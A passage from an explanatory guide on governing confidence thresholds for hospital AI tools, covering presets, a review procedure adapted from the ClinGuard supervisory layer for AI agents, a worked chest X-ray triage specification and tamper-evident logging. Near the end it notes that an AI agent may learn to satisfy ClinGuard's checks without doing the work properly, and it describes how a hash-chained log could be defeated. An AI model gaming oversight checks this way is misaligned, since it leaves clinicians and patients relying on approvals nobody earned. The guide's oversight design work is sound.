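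A slider also makes it easy to react to the last memorable mistake, for example by lowering the threshold slightly after a missed case and raising it again after a week of false alarms. A hospital that sees 100 pneumothoraces a month and changes the threshold every month will never have enough cases at one setting to distinguish a sensitivity of 95% from one of 90%.

Presets can fail in other ways. The best threshold for a hospital may lie between two of them. An update may change a preset's performance but not its name. Manufacturers may choose presets by a statistical rule, as Aidoc did. Its four additional operating points maximize sensitivity or specificity while keeping the lower confidence limit of the other at 80% or more. That rule does not factor in the harm of missing a dissection. At 25 dissections per 1,000 scans, moving from the most specific point to the most sensitive adds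 about 40 false alarms for each extra dissection found. A hospital that would accept 50 false alarms per extra dissection should not use the most specific point.

Presets are better in live use for a setting that affects a whole department. A slider is more useful in the test software, where people preparing a change can try any value on stored scores without affecting patients.

### A procedure for changing a threshold

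*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for setting and recording thresholds. The ClinGuard system is a supervisory layer for AI agents that do coordination work, such as arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility. It checks each action before the agent can carry it out. One threshold is a confidence level, initially 0.9, below which the system does not approve an action by itself.

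ClinGuard is a proposal that no hospital has used in live care. The team measured its speed and response to planted faults, but did not test whether the procedure leads to better thresholds. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults planted in proposals based on synthetic patient records. However, it approved none of the 674 actions in another test, partly because the records lacked required forms. It is therefore unclear how it would treat actions that deserve approval.

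The procedure is sensible, and a hospital could adapt it to a diagnostic score as follows. The first step is not in the published version.

1. The person who wants the change writes down the reason, and how many false alarms the hospital would accept to find one more case, before anyone sees results.
2. The new threshold runs silently while the old one stays in force. If the hospital has stored every score, it can calculate the effect from recent months instead.
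3. Clinicians who had no part in the proposal review a sample of cases, most of them close to the cut-off, without seeing the scores.
4. The owner of the setting chooses a value and records the rationale, the results and any disagreement among the reviewers.
5. A named person other than the proposer approves the change.
6. The hospital switches at a recorded time and monitors the alert rate, overrides and missed cases. If a measure crosses a limit set in advance, the old threshold comes back and the new one returns to silent running.
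7. The hospital repeats the review after any update to the model, the imaging machine or the rules for following up a flag.

Reviewing only cases near the threshold saves a lot of work. Suppose a hospital is considering lowering its threshold from 0.30 to 0.20, and 1,200 of its last 20,000 X-rays scored between those values. The other 18,800 get the same result at either threshold, so reviewers read a random 300 of the 1,200 and find 3 with a pneumothorax. The lower threshold would then have found about 12 more cases and raised about 1,188 more false alarms, or about 99 per additional case found.

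With only 3 positive cases, the true number of false alarms per case could be anywhere from about 34 to 290. A hospital that would accept up to 20 can reject the change on this evidence, but one that would accept up to 100 needs to review more X-rays. Wu and colleagues suggest a few hundred cases for each unit as a working minimum, but state that nobody has validated this as a general sample size. Hospitals also cannot estimate the system's overall sensitivity from a sample near the cut-off. That requires larger studies, like those that tuberculosis and mammography programmes have needed.

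Wu and colleagues keep disagreements between reviewers, treating them as a sign that the rule is unclear. If two radiologists cannot agree whether a faint line is a pneumothorax, a better threshold won't help until the department decides which findings it wants the tool to flag.

Clinicians do not agree on who should give the approval. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians about AI agents that prescribe drugs and asked who should be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold at which a case goes to a person. No single answer got a majority, but 59.5% chose either a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with several kinds of stakeholders, while 5.3% chose AI companies. The survey suggests that clinicians want someone other than the seller to decide, but it does not show that they want their own hospital to.

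ClinGuard applies stricter checks to rule changes that allow more actions than to those that block more. Somebody has to review any actions that a new rule would newly block, but a named person has to approve any that it would newly allow first. For a diagnostic tool, the equivalent is to take extra care before raising a threshold, because cases that are no longer flagged may get no further attention.

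The framework also lets local staff change a confidence threshold, a time limit or the choice of reviewer within a declared range, with approval from a safety and operations board. They cannot switch off the checks or the logging, or let an unresolved doubt count as approval. The software rejects any value outside the range, which would have stopped the radiology department in the liability example from moving its threshold to 0.10 after a missed cancer.

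A full review is too slow when something is going wrong. The hospital should instead pause the tool or, if the model and machines have not changed since the last threshold was approved, return to that threshold. It can choose a new threshold once it has the evidence.

### A worked specification

The following example specification is for an invented hospital. Its chest X-ray triage tool looks for pneumothorax and pleural effusion, moves flagged X-rays up the reading queue and never moves any X-ray down. A radiologist reads every X-ray. The hospital takes about 5,000 a month. The tool's pneumothorax presets have the test results shown earlier. The AI committee consists of radiologists, emergency doctors, a data specialist and a patient representative.

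The first table sets out who controls each setting and what evidence a change requires.

| Control | Holder | Permitted range | Default | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax threshold | AI committee proposes, medical director approves | 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40 | 0.30 | Three months of stored scores and a blind review of at least 300 X-rays between the old and new thresholds |
| Weekend threshold, from Friday noon | Radiologist in charge | 0.20 or 0.30 | 0.30 | None for each switch, because the committee has tested both |
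| Findings that raise priority | AI committee | Pneumothorax, pleural effusion or both | Both | A count of the X-rays that each finding would move up |
| Who gets the alert | AI committee, with the emergency department | Reading queue, or queue and a phone message | Queue only | Two weeks of silent running, with messages counted per person and shift |
| Score next to the image | Each radiologist | Hidden, or shown after the first reading | Hidden | Short training on what the score means |
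| Priority of one X-ray | Radiologist or requesting doctor | Any level | The tool's suggestion | None |
| Pause | Any radiologist on duty can pause, head of radiology restarts | Running or paused | Running | None to pause, a successful run on stored test X-rays to restart |
| Software version | Manufacturer supplies, AI committee accepts | Versions tested at this hospital | Last accepted version | A run on 1,000 stored X-rays, 150 of them with a pneumothorax |

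The second table covers what staff see, what the system records and when somebody has to look at the setting again.

| Control | On-screen display | Log entry | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax threshold | "Balanced setting (0.30). Misses about 1 in 20. No alert does not rule out pneumothorax." | Old and new value, reason, evidence, proposer, approver, time | Alert rate for pneumothorax outside 6–10% for a week, any update to the tool or an X-ray machine, or one year |
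| Weekend threshold | "High sensitivity until Monday 08:00" | Who switched, start and end | Flagged X-rays wait longer than on weekdays |
| Findings that raise priority | "Checks for pneumothorax and effusion only" | Old and new list, approver, time | The manufacturer adds or changes a finding |
| Who gets the alert | Name of the recipient and time of delivery | Recipient, delivery time, opening time | More than 10% of alerts unopened after 30 minutes |
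| Score next to the image | Score, threshold and "not a probability" | Whether the radiologist saw the score, and when | Radiologists accept more wrong outputs in test cases when they see the score |
| Priority of one X-ray | The tool's priority and the clinician's | Both priorities, who changed it, optional reason | Monthly sample of changed and unchanged priorities |
| Pause | "AI triage off since 09:20. No X-rays are being prioritised." | Who paused, reason, length, who restarted | Every pause |
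| Software version | Version number, with a notice for two weeks after a change | Version, test results, approver, date | Every new version |

The rationale for the main threshold can be short. The committee might write that it accepts up to 50 unnecessary early readings to bring one pneumothorax forward, and that lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 requires about 30 for each additional pneumothorax brought forward, while lowering it from 0.30 to 0.20 requires about 138. Anyone who disagrees can then dispute the limit of 50 or the measurements.

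The weekend threshold of 0.20 needs a separate rationale: a flag missed on a weekend can delay a patient's care by two days instead of a few hours. Without that rationale, the two settings would appear to contradict each other.

The alert-rate limits are based on the test figures. At a setting of 0.30, the tool should flag about 7.7% of X-rays for pneumothorax. In a week with about 1,150 X-rays, chance alone could move the rate between roughly 6% and 9%, so narrower limits would often suggest a fault in the tool when there was none. The hospital should replace these figures with its own after a few months.

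The software should enforce as much of the specification as it can, for example by offering only the three permitted thresholds in the settings menu.

A language-model tool like the one Korom and colleagues studied also needs a row for the prompt. The permitted range would be a list of approved prompt versions, and the evidence would come from rerunning the tool on past visits with known answers.

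### What should the log record?

A hospital needs one log for settings and another for cases. For each setting, Wu and colleagues would record the current value and its range, the unit it applies to, the cases that reviewers judged, the rationale, the approver and the date of the last recalibration. For each case, the hospital should record the score, the threshold in use, the versions of the model and the imaging machine's software, what the clinician saw and what the clinician decided.

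The case log has to include cases without an alert. Suppose a hospital patient collapses on a Saturday, and a radiologist then finds a pneumothorax on an X-ray from Friday evening. The case log shows a score of 0.27 and a threshold of 0.30. The settings log shows that the radiologist in charge had not switched to the weekend threshold, at which the tool would have flagged the X-ray. The hospital can now consider whether the switch should be automatic. If the case log held only alerts, nobody could tell this case from one with a score of 0.02, which the tool would not have flagged at any permitted threshold.

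For screening, the log has to last longer than the two years that interval cancers can take to appear.

A log is weak evidence if people can alter it after an incident. ClinGuard calculates a short code, called a hash, from the content of each log entry and stores it in the next entry. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the stored copy, so checking the whole log reveals the change. In the team's tests, checking 100,000 entries took less than a second.

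Wu and colleagues point out that a hash-chained log makes tampering visible but not impossible. A person with enough access could cut off the end of the chain or replace both the log and the software that checks it. They therefore also require storage that nobody can overwrite, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight body, and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside witness. A small hospital could get much of the benefit by sending its settings log to someone outside the department every week.

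A hash cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. An administrator can write "clinical need" as the reason for every change, and a radiologist can accept an output without looking at the image.

Someone also has to review the log. ClinGuard raises an alarm when its approval rate reaches 100% without a recent change in policy, because the AI agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly. A hospital could monitor its staff's use of a tool in the same way. If a department has followed every output for three months, the tool may have been right every time, or nobody may have been checking. A few test cases with known errors would help show which.
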